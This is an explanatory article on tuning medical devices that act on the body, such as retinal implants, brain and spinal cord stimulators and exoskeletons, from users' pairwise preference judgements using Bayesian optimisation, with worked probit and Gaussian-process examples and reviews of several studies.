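# Human-in-the-loop feedback as a training signal for medical devices that act on the body

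## Devices that act on the body and what their users can judge

Some medical devices treat people by delivering electricity or force to the body. A retinal implant stimulates the eye of a blind person, who then sees spots of light. A deep brain stimulator sends pulses into the brain to reduce tremor or stiffness, a spinal cord stimulator sends them to the spinal cord to relieve pain, and a powered exoskeleton pushes on the legs during walking. A device setting that suits one person may be useless or unpleasant for another. Users feel the result, so their judgements can help identify better settings. Procedures that repeatedly adjust a device's settings in response to a person's judgements or measured responses are called human-in-the-loop optimisation. How far clinicians can rely on such a procedure depends on how much of the device's action the user can perceive.

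### From camera image to phosphene

The Argus II is the most widely used retinal implant so far, with roughly 500 recipients, according to Hou, Nanduri and colleagues (2024) in *Axonal stimulation affects the linear summation of single-point perception*. It is for people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the retina but spares some of the nerve cells behind them. The user wears glasses with a small camera. A processing unit converts the video into commands for electrical pulses and sends them through a wireless coil to the implant. The implant's 60 platinum discs, each a fifth of a millimetre across, lie on the retina in a 6 by 10 grid.

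Science Corp. (2026) sells a newer implant, PRIMA, in Europe and the United Kingdom and is waiting for approval in the United States. Science Corp. says the PRIMA glasses project near-infrared light onto a chip two millimetres square, which turns the light into electrical stimulation. According to BrightFocus' *PRIMA Implant Brings Vision Restoration Within Reach*, the chip has 378 light-powered pixels.

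Each disc of the Argus II is an electrode, a small metal contact that passes current into tissue. The current comes in two-phase pulses. It flows in one direction for a fraction of a millisecond and then in the other, so the two phases leave no net charge behind. Three numbers describe the pulses on an electrode: amplitude, the strength of the current in microamperes (millionths of an ampere); pulse duration, the length of one phase; and frequency, the number of pulses per second. The stimulus is the whole set of pulses the device delivers, with these three numbers specified for every electrode. In a typical laboratory test on an Argus II user, one electrode runs at 20 pulses per second for a quarter of a second, with 0.45 milliseconds per phase. The electrode delivers five pulses, and current flows for less than five milliseconds in total.

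The percept is what the user sees, hears or feels as a result of the device's action. With a visual implant, it is usually a phosphene, a spot or shape of light.

### Why the same stimulus looks different to different people

An engineer cannot treat the electrodes of an Argus implant as pixels that each produce one small round dot, and draw any picture by switching on the right ones. In *A model of ganglion axon pathways accounts for percepts*, Beyeler, Nanduri and colleagues (2019) stimulated one electrode at a time in four Argus users, one of whom had an older 16-electrode version, and had them trace what they saw. They stimulated each electrode five times, in random order among the others. Few of the drawings were dots. One participant drew mostly ovals and roundish spots, another drew only thin straight or curved lines, and a third drew ovals, wedges and triangles. Poor drawing does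 not account for this. When the participants traced shapes made of felt that they had explored by hand, their errors were similar in size to the variation between repeated drawings of the same phosphene. The differences between people and between electrodes were much larger.

The main explanation is the wiring of the retina. The retina's output cells send long fibres across its surface to the optic nerve. Current from an electrode can activate a fibre that passes underneath, and the person then sees light at the place in the visual field that the fibre's own cell serves, which may correspond to a point on the retina hundreds of micrometres away. The phosphene therefore stretches along the path of the fibres. Beyeler and colleagues built this into a forward model, which predicts what a given person will see in response to a stimulus. The model uses a map of the fibres fitted to the dimensions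 of each person's eye, and two distances that describe how quickly sensitivity falls off to the side of a fibre and along it. For the participant who drew ovals and spots, the fitted distances were 315 micrometres to the side and 500 along the fibre. For the participant who drew only lines, they were 144 and about 1,400. Numbers like these, which adapt a model to one person, are called patient parameters.

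The model predicted the drawings of all four people better than a dot-per-electrode model did. The fibre map accounted for between 39 and 57 per cent of the variance in phosphene orientation in three participants, but only 2 per cent in the one who saw only lines. Other differences between eyes probably explain some of the rest. Disease kills different cells in different people, and an electrode further from the retina spreads its current over a wider area. When several electrodes were active together, earlier experiments often failed to predict the combined percept by adding up the percepts from each electrode. However, Hou and colleagues tested three Argus II users with two electrodes at a time and found that simple measures such as area and perimeter did add up fairly well.

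People also differ in their perceptual threshold, the lowest current amplitude at which they see anything. In *Efficient Spatial Estimation of Perceptual Thresholds for Retinal Implants*, Sadeghi and Beyeler (2025) worked with thresholds from four Argus II users, and the measuring procedure had to search from 40 to 677 microamperes, a seventeen-fold range, to cover them. Clinicians could skip this search if they could work out the threshold from a scan of the eye. *Patient-specific computational models of retinal prostheses* tested a similar approach in seven Argus II users, with four measurements: electrode impedance, distance from the retina, retinal thickness and scar tissue. The measurements explained 55 to 85 per cent of the variation in threshold between electrodes in five of the users, but only 5 to 11 per cent in the other two, so for people like those two, clinicians have little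 choice at present but to ask what they see.

### Setting a device by hand

Clinicians question patients at length when fitting an Argus II retinal prosthesis. *The Argus-II Retinal Prosthesis Implantation* describes a fitting that begins with a check for electrodes whose electrical resistance is too high, followed by a quick scan at several amplitudes to find the electrodes that produce phosphenes. For each of these electrodes, the clinician then finds the threshold, usually defined as the current at which the patient sees a phosphene half of the time. The clinician uses the results to make a file that maps the camera signal to pulses, and stores several versions on the processing unit, for example one for normal light, one for dim light and one that picks out edges. *Effect of the electrode array-retina gap distance on visual function* notes that clinicians may reprogram the device regularly,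 as the array or the patient's responses change.

Finding the thresholds takes most of the effort. *A Patient-Specific Computational Framework for the Argus II Implant* reports sessions in which one patient answered "yes" or "no" to 300 to 400 stimuli in an hour. Each block of trials included 32 with no stimulus, to catch false alarms, and the researchers discarded one block out of five because the patient had said "yes" to more than a quarter of these blanks. Sadeghi and Beyeler estimate that even efficient methods need 11 to 30 trials per electrode, or 600 to 1,800 for a full array, which would take about an hour and a half to six hours at that patient's pace. A threshold also measures only whether the person saw something, not whether the phosphene was a dot or a streak, or whether sixty of them together looked like a door.

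Deep brain stimulation relies on the same kind of trial and error, but with fewer contacts, and the feedback is a change in symptoms or a side effect. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* (Koeglsperger, Palleis and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard routine for Parkinson's disease. The clinician holds pulse duration at 60 microseconds and frequency at 130 pulses per second, picks one contact on the implanted lead, and raises the amplitude in small steps until symptoms improve. The clinician then keeps raising it until a side effect appears, such as pulling of the facial muscles. The gap between the two amplitudes is the therapeutic window. After repeating this for every contact, the clinician chooses the one that helps at the lowest current and has the widest window.

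Much of the evidence in this routine comes from examination rather than the patient's opinion. Clinicians like to test rigidity because it disappears within 20 seconds of effective stimulation and does not depend on the patient's fatigue or cooperation. Even so, Koeglsperger and colleagues say that the adjustment depends largely on personal experience, and a more recent survey suggests that clinicians still combine shared habits with their own methods. In *Real-world deep brain stimulation programming practices for Parkinson’s disease in India*, Pal, Rajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 clinicians about which settings they would change for a given symptom. Forty-seven named frequency for tremor, and 45 named amplitude for rigidity. They agreed less on how to begin. Thirty-five said they usually combined the contact-by-contact test with BrainSense, a feature that records brain signals through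 the implant, and 22 said they usually used the contact-by-contact test alone (they could choose more than one strategy). Forty set aside 30 to 90 minutes for a first session with leads on both sides of the brain.

### The learning loop

A learning algorithm can take over part of this search, but it first has to deal with the number of settings. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023) simulated an implant with 225 electrodes. Each electrode takes three numbers, so every new image requires 675, too many to find by asking a patient about each. The researchers therefore trained an encoder, a neural network that turns a desired percept, such as a camera image, into a stimulus. The human-in-the-loop process then has to learn only the 13 parameters that adapt the encoder to a particular patient, including the position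 and rotation of the implant and the way brightness grows with amplitude.

In each round of the loop, the system takes an image, such as a handwritten digit, and two different guesses at the patient parameters. The encoder produces one stimulus from each guess, and the device delivers them in turn. The user perceives both and says which is better. Each such trial is called a comparison, or in some papers a duel. The answer updates a statistical model of the preference function, a hidden score for how much this user likes each option. The system then uses the updated model to choose the next pair, which consists of the option with the highest estimated score and the rival whose score is most uncertain, and repeats the comparison with another image. This method of choosing pairs is called preferential Bayesian optimisation.

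Granley and colleagues tested the loop on simulated patients. Each update, together with a new pair to compare, took three seconds on average, so a session with a real person might last minutes. Each simulated patient was a program with its own patient parameters, and it tended to prefer whichever predicted percept was closer to the target image. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can find good parameters when the user's preferences follow that rule. Blind users may judge by something else, which the researchers list as a limitation.

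Developers of language models use a similar loop. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. They usually pool many raters' comparisons into one preference model, whereas each device here is tuned using its own user's comparisons.

### What the user can report, and when

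A comparison takes seconds, but not all of a stimulus's effects on the body appear that quickly. Users feel some effects at once, feel others only later, and never feel the rest. A single device can produce all three kinds of effect.

Users see the shape of a phosphene immediately. If one stimulus produces a thin line and the next a round spot, a user can say right away which looks more like the target, and the loop can use that answer in the next trial.

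Deep brain stimulation can reduce dystonia, a disorder in which involuntary muscle contractions twist the body into abnormal postures, but patients often feel relief only after days or weeks. *Evaluation of a programming algorithm for deep brain stimulation in dystonia* (Steigerwald, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) followed up a trial in 40 patients whose clinicians had tried each electrode contact for 60 to 90 seconds. The clinicians could choose only 28 per cent of the active contacts based on immediate improvement. For the others, they relied on anatomy or on whether the patient saw phosphenes, a side effect showing that the contact lay near the optic tract. The protocol then kept contact and amplitude fixed for at least three months unless the patient could not tolerate them.

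Symptoms of the same illness can also respond at different speeds. In Parkinson's disease, deep brain stimulation typically stops tremor almost instantly, while axial symptoms, which affect the trunk, posture and gait, may take hours or days to improve. *Changes in elbow flexion EMG morphology during adjustment of deep brain stimulator* reports a wait of at least five minutes after each change of settings, but notes that the effect on slower symptoms might not fully appear within a single session.

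Users cannot feel the electrical charge that enters their tissue. They may notice a percept, but sometimes there is none. The charge per phase is the current multiplied by the duration of one half of a two-phase pulse. In the data that Sadeghi and Beyeler used, the device's safety limits capped the current at 677 microamperes, and an electrode that needed more than this to produce a percept was recorded at the maximum value. At the cap, with 0.45 milliseconds per phase, such an electrode delivers about 0.3 microcoulombs per phase. Its user would usually report seeing nothing, even though the charge is the same as for an electrode that produces a bright phosphene at that setting.

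## Learning a user's preferences from comparisons

Many systems ask users to compare settings, then infer each user's preference function from the answers. Having users try each setting and score it out of ten would be the most direct way to learn from their judgements.

### Why ask for a comparison

Scores are useful only if the user's scale stays the same. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), scales vary from person to person, drift over time, and depend heavily on early experiences, an effect called anchoring. A visual prosthesis user whose first phosphene is very bright may give all the later ones lower scores. Differences between people matter little when a device learns from only one user, but drift matters more, particularly if the user tests settings at home for months. In a comparison, the user judges both options at about the same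 time, so a shift in the scale affects both.

A comparison contains less information than a pair of scores. A user who gives one setting an 8 and another a 3 has said which is better and by how much. Researchers can convert scores into comparisons but not the other way round, so scores would be the better choice if people gave them as reliably as comparisons. But *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which a single score was often much noisier than a single comparison. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for common versions of the method, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal setting is of the same order as the number of scores. This result ignores constant factors, so a real user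 might still have to answer several times as many questions.

Comparisons also have weaknesses. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce, and sometimes have no preference at all. They had 360 people judge text summaries and colour-enhanced images through six interfaces, and they recommend letting users rank several options at once and indicate how far apart the options are. This is practical for images, which stay on the screen, but someone with an implant usually perceives one stimulus at a time and would have to remember all the earlier ones.

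Designers can also combine ratings with comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) finds that ratings take little effort and quickly provide a rough picture, but separate the best options poorly. Comparisons between those options are then worth the extra effort, it finds. Some researchers still use numerical feedback alone. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites several experiments with real robots in which people gave such feedback and the software needed no preference model.

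### From answers to probabilities

Let g1 and g2 be a user's hidden scores for two settings. A perfectly consistent user would always choose the setting with the higher score. Real users contradict themselves, especially when the two settings are nearly as good as each other. The probit model allows for this by making the answer a matter of probability:

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ(g1 − g2)

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below a given value. If the two scores are equal, the user chooses setting 1 half the time. If setting 1 scores half a unit higher, the user chooses it 69 per cent of the time. This rises to 84 per cent for a lead of one unit and 98 per cent for a lead of two.

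The formula follows from assuming that the user forms an impression of each setting, equal to its score plus a random error, and picks the one that seems better. It also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 1. One unit of score is therefore the typical size of the user's error in a comparison.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the predicted answers. A clinician therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the winning setting is good or merely the least bad, and has to ask the user separately.

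Suppose a clinician is tuning a spinal cord stimulator, and the user is about to compare 40 pulses per second (40 Hz) with 100 Hz. Before the comparison, the system represents the uncertainty in each setting's score with a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). If the two scores are unrelated, their difference has mean 0 and variance 2, and the predicted chance that the user prefers 40 Hz is 50 per cent.

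The user prefers 40 Hz. The system now applies Bayes' rule: it takes every possible value of the difference and multiplies its prior probability by the probability of this answer if that value were true. Values far above zero keep almost all of their weight, because they made the answer nearly certain. Values far below zero lose almost all of it. After rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to one, the mean of the difference is

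2 × 0.399 / (0.5 × √3) ≈ 0.92

where 2 is the prior variance, 0.399 is the height of the bell curve at zero, 0.5 is the chance of a win before the answer, and 3 is the prior variance plus 1 for the user's error. The variance falls from 2 to about 1.15.

If the true difference were exactly 0.92, 40 Hz would win again 82 per cent of the time. But the difference is still uncertain, so the system has to average over all the values it could have. Fauvel and Chalk (2021) give the formula for this average, Φ(mean / √(1 + variance)), in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*. Here the result is about 73 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the user's first answer. If the user chose 100 Hz in a second trial, the mean would return to zero, but the variance would be smaller than at the start, because two conflicting answers suggest that the user likes the two settings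 about equally.

### Spreading each answer to similar settings

A user cannot try every frequency. A Gaussian process lets the system draw conclusions about frequencies the user has not tried. It is a probability model for a whole function, in this case the preference function. It assigns a bell curve to the score at every setting and specifies how closely the scores at any two settings are related. The rule for this relation is called the kernel. One common kernel sets the correlation between two scores to

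exp(−distance² / (2 × length scale²))

where the length scale determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. With a length scale of 15 Hz, the scores at 40 and 50 Hz have a correlation of 0.80, while those at 40 and 100 Hz are practically unrelated.

In the example, the win for 40 Hz changes three expected scores. The score of 40 Hz rises from 0 to 0.46 and that of 100 Hz falls from 0 to −0.46, giving the difference of 0.92. The score of 50 Hz rises to 0.37, even though the user has never tried it. The model now gives 50 Hz a 70 per cent chance of beating 100 Hz.

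The kernel also determines how much the model can learn from a comparison. If the user had compared 40 Hz with 45 Hz, the correlation between the two scores would have been 0.95 and the variance of their difference only 0.11. A win for either setting would have raised its predicted chance of winning again from 50 to just 53 per cent, because the answer depends mostly on the user's error when two settings are almost the same.

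If the length scale is too long, the system applies each answer to settings where it does not hold, and if it is too short, the system has to test every region separately. Granley and colleagues chose their kernel and its parameters in advance, using 600 random comparisons from each of ten other simulated patients. Estimating them during the session would have slowed the loop and risked overfitting, or fitting the noise in a few answers. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) describes five Gaussian-process models for preferences of this kind and the situations each one suits.

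### Choosing the next comparison

Choosing pairs at random would waste many of the user's answers on poor settings. Fauvel and Chalk instead propose a rule called the Maximally Uncertain Challenge, which Granley and colleagues later used with simulated implant users. Each pair consists of a champion, the setting with the highest expected score, and a challenger, the setting whose chance of beating the champion is most uncertain.

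A user's answer can be hard to predict for two reasons. There may be little information about the challenger, or the information may show that the two settings are equally good, in which case the answer is random and adds almost nothing. Fauvel and Chalk's rule uses only the first kind of uncertainty, so it differs from choosing the challenger whose result is hardest to predict. The table applies their formula to three possible challengers. The champion's lead is its score minus the challenger's, and the last column is the quantity that the rule maximises.

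| Challenger | Champion's lead (mean, variance) | Chance that the champion wins | Variance of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, equally good | 0, 0.05 | 50% | 0.008 |
| Little known | 0, 2 | 50% | 0.116 |
| Little known, probably much worse | 3, 2 | 96% | 0.013 |

The rule picks the challenger whose score is uncertain but expected to be no lower than the champion's. It avoids the equally uncertain setting that would probably lose, because the user would almost certainly choose the champion and the answer would change little.

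Fauvel and Chalk tested nine rules for choosing which settings to compare. They used 34 standard mathematical functions with simulated answers, ran each rule for 80 comparisons, and repeated every run 40 times. They then ranked the rules on each function and added up points across all 34. Their rule and an older one tied for first with 141 points. The older rule picks the challenger by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its expected score. Random pairs scored 21, and expected improvement, another established rule, scored only 23, probably because it often paired a setting with itself. The ranking changed considerably from one function to the next, and Granley and colleagues found that other popular rules worked about as well as Fauvel and Chalk's in their own simulations. The choice among the better rules therefore seems to matter less than avoiding the bad ones.

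### Why the method suits a few settings

Each answer to a question with two options provides at most one bit of information, so twenty answers can single out one option among at most 2²⁰, or about a million, and only if the user makes no errors. Granley and colleagues' simulated implant needs 675 numbers for each image. Even if each number could only be high or low, finding the right combination would take at least 675 correct answers, and the next image would require a new search.

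A Gaussian process reduces the number of comparisons a user must answer because each answer also applies to similar options. With many settings to adjust, however, few options are similar. If two options differ by two thirds of a length scale in every setting, the correlation between their scores is 0.80 with one setting, 0.26 with six, 0.06 with thirteen, and about 0.001 with thirty. With thirty settings, an answer about one option is almost irrelevant to the other. The method can work with more settings if most of them hardly affect the user, or if preferences change very slowly across them, but designers cannot count on either.

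Granley and colleagues say Bayesian optimisation is usually limited to fewer than 30 settings, and their 13 patient parameters are within that limit. Researchers working with simpler devices usually fix most settings by other means and learn the remaining few from the user.

### Spinal cord stimulation at home

*Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation* (Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test in people with implants. The five participants came from the E-STAND trial (Epidural Stimulation After Neurologic Damage), which examines whether stimulation can restore some voluntary movement and automatic functions, such as blood pressure regulation, after a spinal cord injury. All five had been injured more than a year earlier and had no voluntary movement below the level of the injury.

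The implant's 16 electrodes allow trillions of possible settings, so the clinicians first chose which electrodes to use, based on leg movements, recordings of muscle activity and, at the third visit, the participant's preference. The algorithm then searched only over frequency and pulse duration. Participants adjusted the amplitude themselves with a remote control every time they used a setting. The preference model therefore includes pulse duration but not amplitude, although the charge per phase depends on both.

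At each of the first 12 follow-up visits, 30 to 45 days apart, the clinicians loaded 15 settings into the stimulator, some for movement and some for automatic functions. Participants did not know a setting's numerical values. They used one movement setting per day, did a leg exercise with it, and reported in an online survey that evening whether it was better than the previous day's. They could also compare it with any other setting they had used since the last visit. After each month, the researchers fitted a Gaussian process with the probit model to all the answers so far and chose the next batch. A typical batch of nine movement settings had six new ones and three earlier favourites, so that participants would not spend a whole month on untested settings. The researchers arranged the calendar so that the settings with the highest predicted scores were spread among the others, and participants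 compared each of the others with one of them.

Each of the five participants made at least 220 comparisons. At the end, all five preferred frequencies between 28 and 44 Hz, but their preferred pulse durations varied more.

Zhao and colleagues checked the learned preferences in three ways. First, they hid a fifth of each participant's answers, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this until every answer had been hidden once. The predictions were right about 71 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points higher for every 100 additional comparisons a participant had answered, although a trend across five people is weak evidence.

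The second check used new answers. Each participant tried nine or ten familiar settings in a row, doing the leg exercise for 30 seconds with each, and then tried them again in a different order, comparing each setting with the one before. The model predicted 62 of the 96 comparisons correctly. Accuracy averaged 65.6 per cent across participants and was below 50 per cent for one, but it rose to 73 per cent when the researchers counted only comparisons among the four settings the model rated highest. Participants had tested those settings most often, so the model had more data on them. This pattern is reasonable for a search, which needs to be accurate mainly about good settings.

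The user's inconsistency limits the accuracy of any model, so 65.6 per cent is not as low as it looks. If two settings differ by half a unit of score, even predictions from the exact preference function would be right only 69 per cent of the time. The new comparisons also followed 30 seconds of exercise, while the model was trained on judgements made after a day of use.

The third check compared predicted preference scores with sensor recordings of how strongly participants moved their legs in the daily exercise. Movement increased with the preference score up to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, then levelled off. On the fitted curve, movement was about 1.8 times as strong at 0.7 as at zero. Above 0.7, participants may have been choosing for qualities the movement score does not capture, such as comfort, finer control or fewer spasms. One participant's answers about specific effects support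 this, because the best setting for overall preference was 40 Hz with 450 microseconds per phase, while the best for posture and spasms was 36 Hz with 400 microseconds.

Participants also reported better physical and psychological health over the course of the trial. The trial cannot show whether the algorithm caused this, because every participant received both the stimulation and the optimisation, and there was no group whose clinicians chose the settings by hand. The study shows that a model can learn preferences well enough to predict new answers better than chance, and that these preferences are related to movement. It did not test whether the search found better settings than an experienced clinician would have in the same time.

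*Batch Bayesian optimization design for optimizing a neurostimulator* (2020), partly funded by the same E-STAND grant, also chose batches of settings from patients' preferences, but tested the design only in simulations. It replaced the Gaussian process with a model that links each configuration to its immediate neighbours. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) described a search with a patient in a wheelchair. The algorithm began with 132 trials of typical therapy settings and then proposed new ones, each lasting 0.8 seconds. It used electrode recordings to maximise how selectively the stimulation activated particular muscles, while the patient and the therapists scored safety. Muscle recordings avoid the day-long wait for a patient's opinion, but they don't capture anything the patient values besides muscle activity.

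### Faster answers from exoskeleton users

Exoskeleton users can judge a setting after a short walk, so researchers can collect in one session what took Zhao and colleagues weeks. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned a powered hip exoskeleton for five healthy adults with an average age of 25. Six numbers, the timing and strength of the push at three points in a step, determined how hard the motors pushed. Participants tried two settings at a time while walking on a treadmill and said which they preferred. The search stopped after 20 comparisons. A session, including a short test at the end, took about 20 minutes.

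Twenty answers is a small number for tuning six settings. Liu and colleagues note that earlier preference studies used 12 rounds for two settings and 50 rounds for four. To save time, they drew 90 per cent of the candidates for each comparison from the region where the estimated scores were high, and the other 10 per cent at random from the whole range, in case the best candidate lay elsewhere. If a participant had no preference, the system recorded one win for each option, which left the estimated scores unchanged but reduced the uncertainty.

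In the final test, participants chose between the optimised profile and a random one, without being told that the search had ended. They preferred the optimised profile 90.7 per cent of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 65.6 per cent in the spinal cord study, because Zhao and colleagues had to predict choices among settings from the whole range, including many close pairs. Participants in Liu and colleagues' exoskeleton study chose less consistently when the two profiles were similar. A stricter test of the exoskeleton would compare the optimised profile with a good standard profile, or with one the participant had set by hand.

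Liu and colleagues also report that the assistance reduced the energy used in treadmill walking by 14.5 to 15.4 per cent compared with wearing the 3.8-kilogram exoskeleton switched off. Compared with walking without the device, the reduction was 8.6 to 13.0 per cent on the treadmill and 4.5 per cent outdoors. Only two or three participants took part in these measurements, which show that the assistance works but not how much of the benefit comes from personal tuning. A smaller test is more relevant to tuning because it compared random profiles with optimised ones. Averaged over two participants, the random profiles led to 19 to 23 per cent more muscle activity.

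### Sharing answers between conditions

The best assistance at a slow walk may be wrong at a fast one, and repeating the whole search for every speed would tire the user. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, tested whether answers given in one condition can help in another. Their model adds the condition, such as walking speed, to the inputs of the Gaussian process. The correlation between two scores is then the product of the correlation due to the settings and the correlation due to the conditions. As a result, an answer at one speed affects predictions for similar speeds much more than predictions for very different ones.

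The researchers first tried the model on 180 simulated problems, in which they could control how smoothly preferences changed between conditions. For problems with five evenly spaced conditions, the kernel's assumed correlation was 0.88 between neighbours and 0.14 between the two extremes. They scored each estimated preference function by its correlation with the true one, averaged over different amounts of feedback. When preferences changed smoothly, sharing answers across conditions raised the correlation by 0.12 compared with learning each condition separately. It lowered the correlation by 0.12 when preferences in different conditions were unrelated, because the model carried over answers that did not apply. The settings it recommended were also slightly worse in that case.

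Whether sharing helps real users therefore depends on how smoothly their preferences change. Baek and colleagues collected data from nine healthy adults. Six walked with an ankle exoskeleton at three speeds, and six, including three of the walkers, lifted weights with an elbow exoskeleton under five combinations of load and prior exercise. After each trial, participants rated the setting as acceptable, ambiguous or unacceptable and compared it with the previous one. The model also derived comparisons from the ratings and gave them half the weight of the direct comparisons.

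Preferences tended to be more similar in neighbouring conditions. This held for all six participants in each study, although the trend was almost flat for one elbow participant. The researchers then limited each method to a few trials per condition and measured how well it reproduced the preference map estimated from all of a participant's data. With five trials per condition, sharing information across conditions raised the average correlation with the full map from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Learning each condition separately would have needed about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to do as well.

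The advantage of sharing shrank as the data grew. With 20 trials per condition, it was only 0.015 for the ankle, and for the elbow sharing was slightly worse than separate learning. This is partly because the researchers judged both methods against full maps estimated from each condition alone, which separate learning was bound to approach as it got more data. In the elbow study, 20 trials were already most of the 26 available. Predicting unseen answers is a fairer test, and on that test sharing remained slightly better than separate learning in both studies at every amount of data tested.

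All of these comparisons are retrospective. The participants tried settings in an order that did not depend on their answers, and the researchers applied the methods to the recordings afterwards. No one has yet used the shared model to choose settings for these participants as they walked or lifted. A system that did so would need to detect when preferences stop being smooth, because the simulations show that sharing can then do harm.

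The standard model also assumes that a user has one preference function that stays fixed over time, so it treats any change of mind as an error. Baek and colleagues suspect that strong pushes at the wrong moment made some participants in their ankle study wary of strong pushes in general. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their participants may have wanted large movements at first and finer control later, but their model gave answers from the first month the same weight as the most recent ones. Giving old answers less weight would let the model follow such changes, but it would also leave less data to learn from, which is a problem when each answer takes a day.

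## Tuning a learned encoder from the user's choices

Granley and colleagues tune a visual prosthesis in two stages. First, with no patient involved, they train a neural network to design stimuli for anyone whose patient parameters it receives. Then they tune those parameters from the user's choices, keeping the network's learned weights fixed.

### Training the encoder

Training a network takes far more examples than a patient could judge, so the first stage relies on a forward model. *End-to-end optimization of prosthetic vision* (2022) set out the basic design, for implants in the visual cortex. A network turns an image into a stimulus, a phosphene model turns the stimulus into a predicted percept, and training adjusts the network until the percept resembles the image. According to Granley and colleagues, each phosphene in that early version was either on or off.

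Their own forward model describes a retinal implant with 225 electrodes in a 15 by 15 grid. Each active electrode produces a blurred oval of light, and the model adds the ovals together to predict the whole percept. Four rules determine what each oval looks like:

- brightness = a0 × amplitude^a1 + a2 × frequency
- area = ρ × a3 × amplitude
- elongation = λ × (pulse duration / 0.45)^a4
- orientation = ω × direction of the nerve fibres under the electrode

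The symbols a0 to a4, ρ, λ and ω are patient parameters, and pulse duration is in milliseconds. Under these rules, doubling the amplitude doubles the area of the phosphene but multiplies the first brightness term by only 1.34 to 1.54, depending on the patient. A higher frequency makes the phosphene brighter without enlarging it. Because a4 is negative, a longer pulse makes the phosphene rounder. An encoder can therefore lengthen the pulse to make a streak more like a dot, but at the same amplitude this also delivers more charge per phase.

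Granley and colleagues checked the model against thousands of drawings and ratings by people with retinal implants. It predicted the shapes of phosphenes much better than three earlier models but, judging by the scores for three users, still explained on average only 14 to 24 per cent of the variation in area, elongation and orientation. It also ran about 45 times faster than the best earlier model, which made it practical to train a network with it.

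The encoder takes a target image t and a set of patient parameters φ, and produces a stimulus. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

average over t and φ of d(t, f(E(t, φ; w); φ))

The encoder E designs a stimulus for patient φ, the forward model f predicts what that patient would see, and d measures how much the prediction differs from the target image. Training draws new patient parameters at random throughout, so one network learns to serve the whole range of simulated patients. The forward model stays fixed so that training can't reduce the error by changing the simulated eye instead of improving the stimulus.

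The difference between the target t and the predicted percept p is

d(t, p) = (‖t − p‖² + β‖v(t) − v(p)‖²) / number of pixels

The first term adds up the squared differences in brightness, pixel by pixel. In the second, v(t) and v(p) are the internal responses to each image of VGG19, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. This term captures differences in larger features, which a pixel-by-pixel comparison handles badly. The constant β, set to 0.000025, determines how much the second term counts. The formula doesn't include charge or current, so two stimuli that lead to the same predicted percept count as equally good in training, even if one delivers far more charge.

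When the encoder received the correct patient parameters, its average error on new images was 0.05. A separate network, trained to read handwritten digits, recognised 95.6 per cent of the predicted percepts. A naive encoder, which treats each electrode as a pixel, as commercial retinal implants do, had an error of 5.68, and the same network recognised 51 per cent of its percepts.

Granley and colleagues say the finished encoder can handle any target, but all their target images were handwritten digits. Konermann, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Stimulus Encoding for Retinal Implants via Sparse Projected Gradient Descent*, warn that trained encoders may perform poorly on unfamiliar images, and they replace the network with a direct calculation. Their algorithm starts from a table of the percepts that each electrode produces on its own. It adjusts the amplitudes step by step to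 bring the predicted percept closer to the target, and after each step it resets any amplitude outside the allowed range to the nearest permitted value. This keeps each electrode within its own limit but does not limit the total current.

On a simulated 225-electrode implant, the calculation took 6.9 milliseconds to match a standard method of shrinking the image to fit the electrode grid, and its results improved further with more time. Across four simulated patients and three implant sizes, it raised a similarity score (1 means identical images) by 0.051 to 0.265 for pictures of clothing. But for the patient with the largest and most elongated phosphenes, the score for digits rose only from 0.186 to 0.189. A better encoder may not help much with phosphenes like these. The calculation also requires a description of what each electrode's phosphene looks like to the particular user, so Konermann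 and colleagues consider calibration with the user essential with any encoder.

### Thirteen numbers instead of 675

The encoder in Granley and colleagues' study has 45 million weights and produces 675 numbers for each image, but the user's choices change only the 13 patient parameters.

| What the parameters describe | How many | Range searched |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size and elongation of a phosphene (ρ, λ) | 2 | Size varies more than fivefold |
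| How closely phosphenes follow the nerve fibres (ω) | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| How brightness, size and elongation depend on the pulses (a0 to a4) | 5 | Separate range for each |
| Position of the optic disc, where the fibres leave the eye | 2 | 1 millimetre in each direction |
| Position and rotation of the implant | 3 | Up to 0.5 millimetres off centre on each axis, and up to 30 degrees either way |

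Changing any one of these numbers can affect the stimulus for every image. For example, if the search moves the assumed position of the implant, the encoder shifts the whole pattern across the electrodes. The user's answer about a "3" therefore also helps tune the stimulus for a "7", and the target can change from one comparison to the next. After tuning, the encoder produces each new stimulus in less than five milliseconds without further answers from the user.

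However, users can only choose among the encoders that these 13 parameters can produce. If phosphenes near the edge of someone's implant fade after half a second, no parameter describes that fading, so the search can only find the setting that works best despite it.

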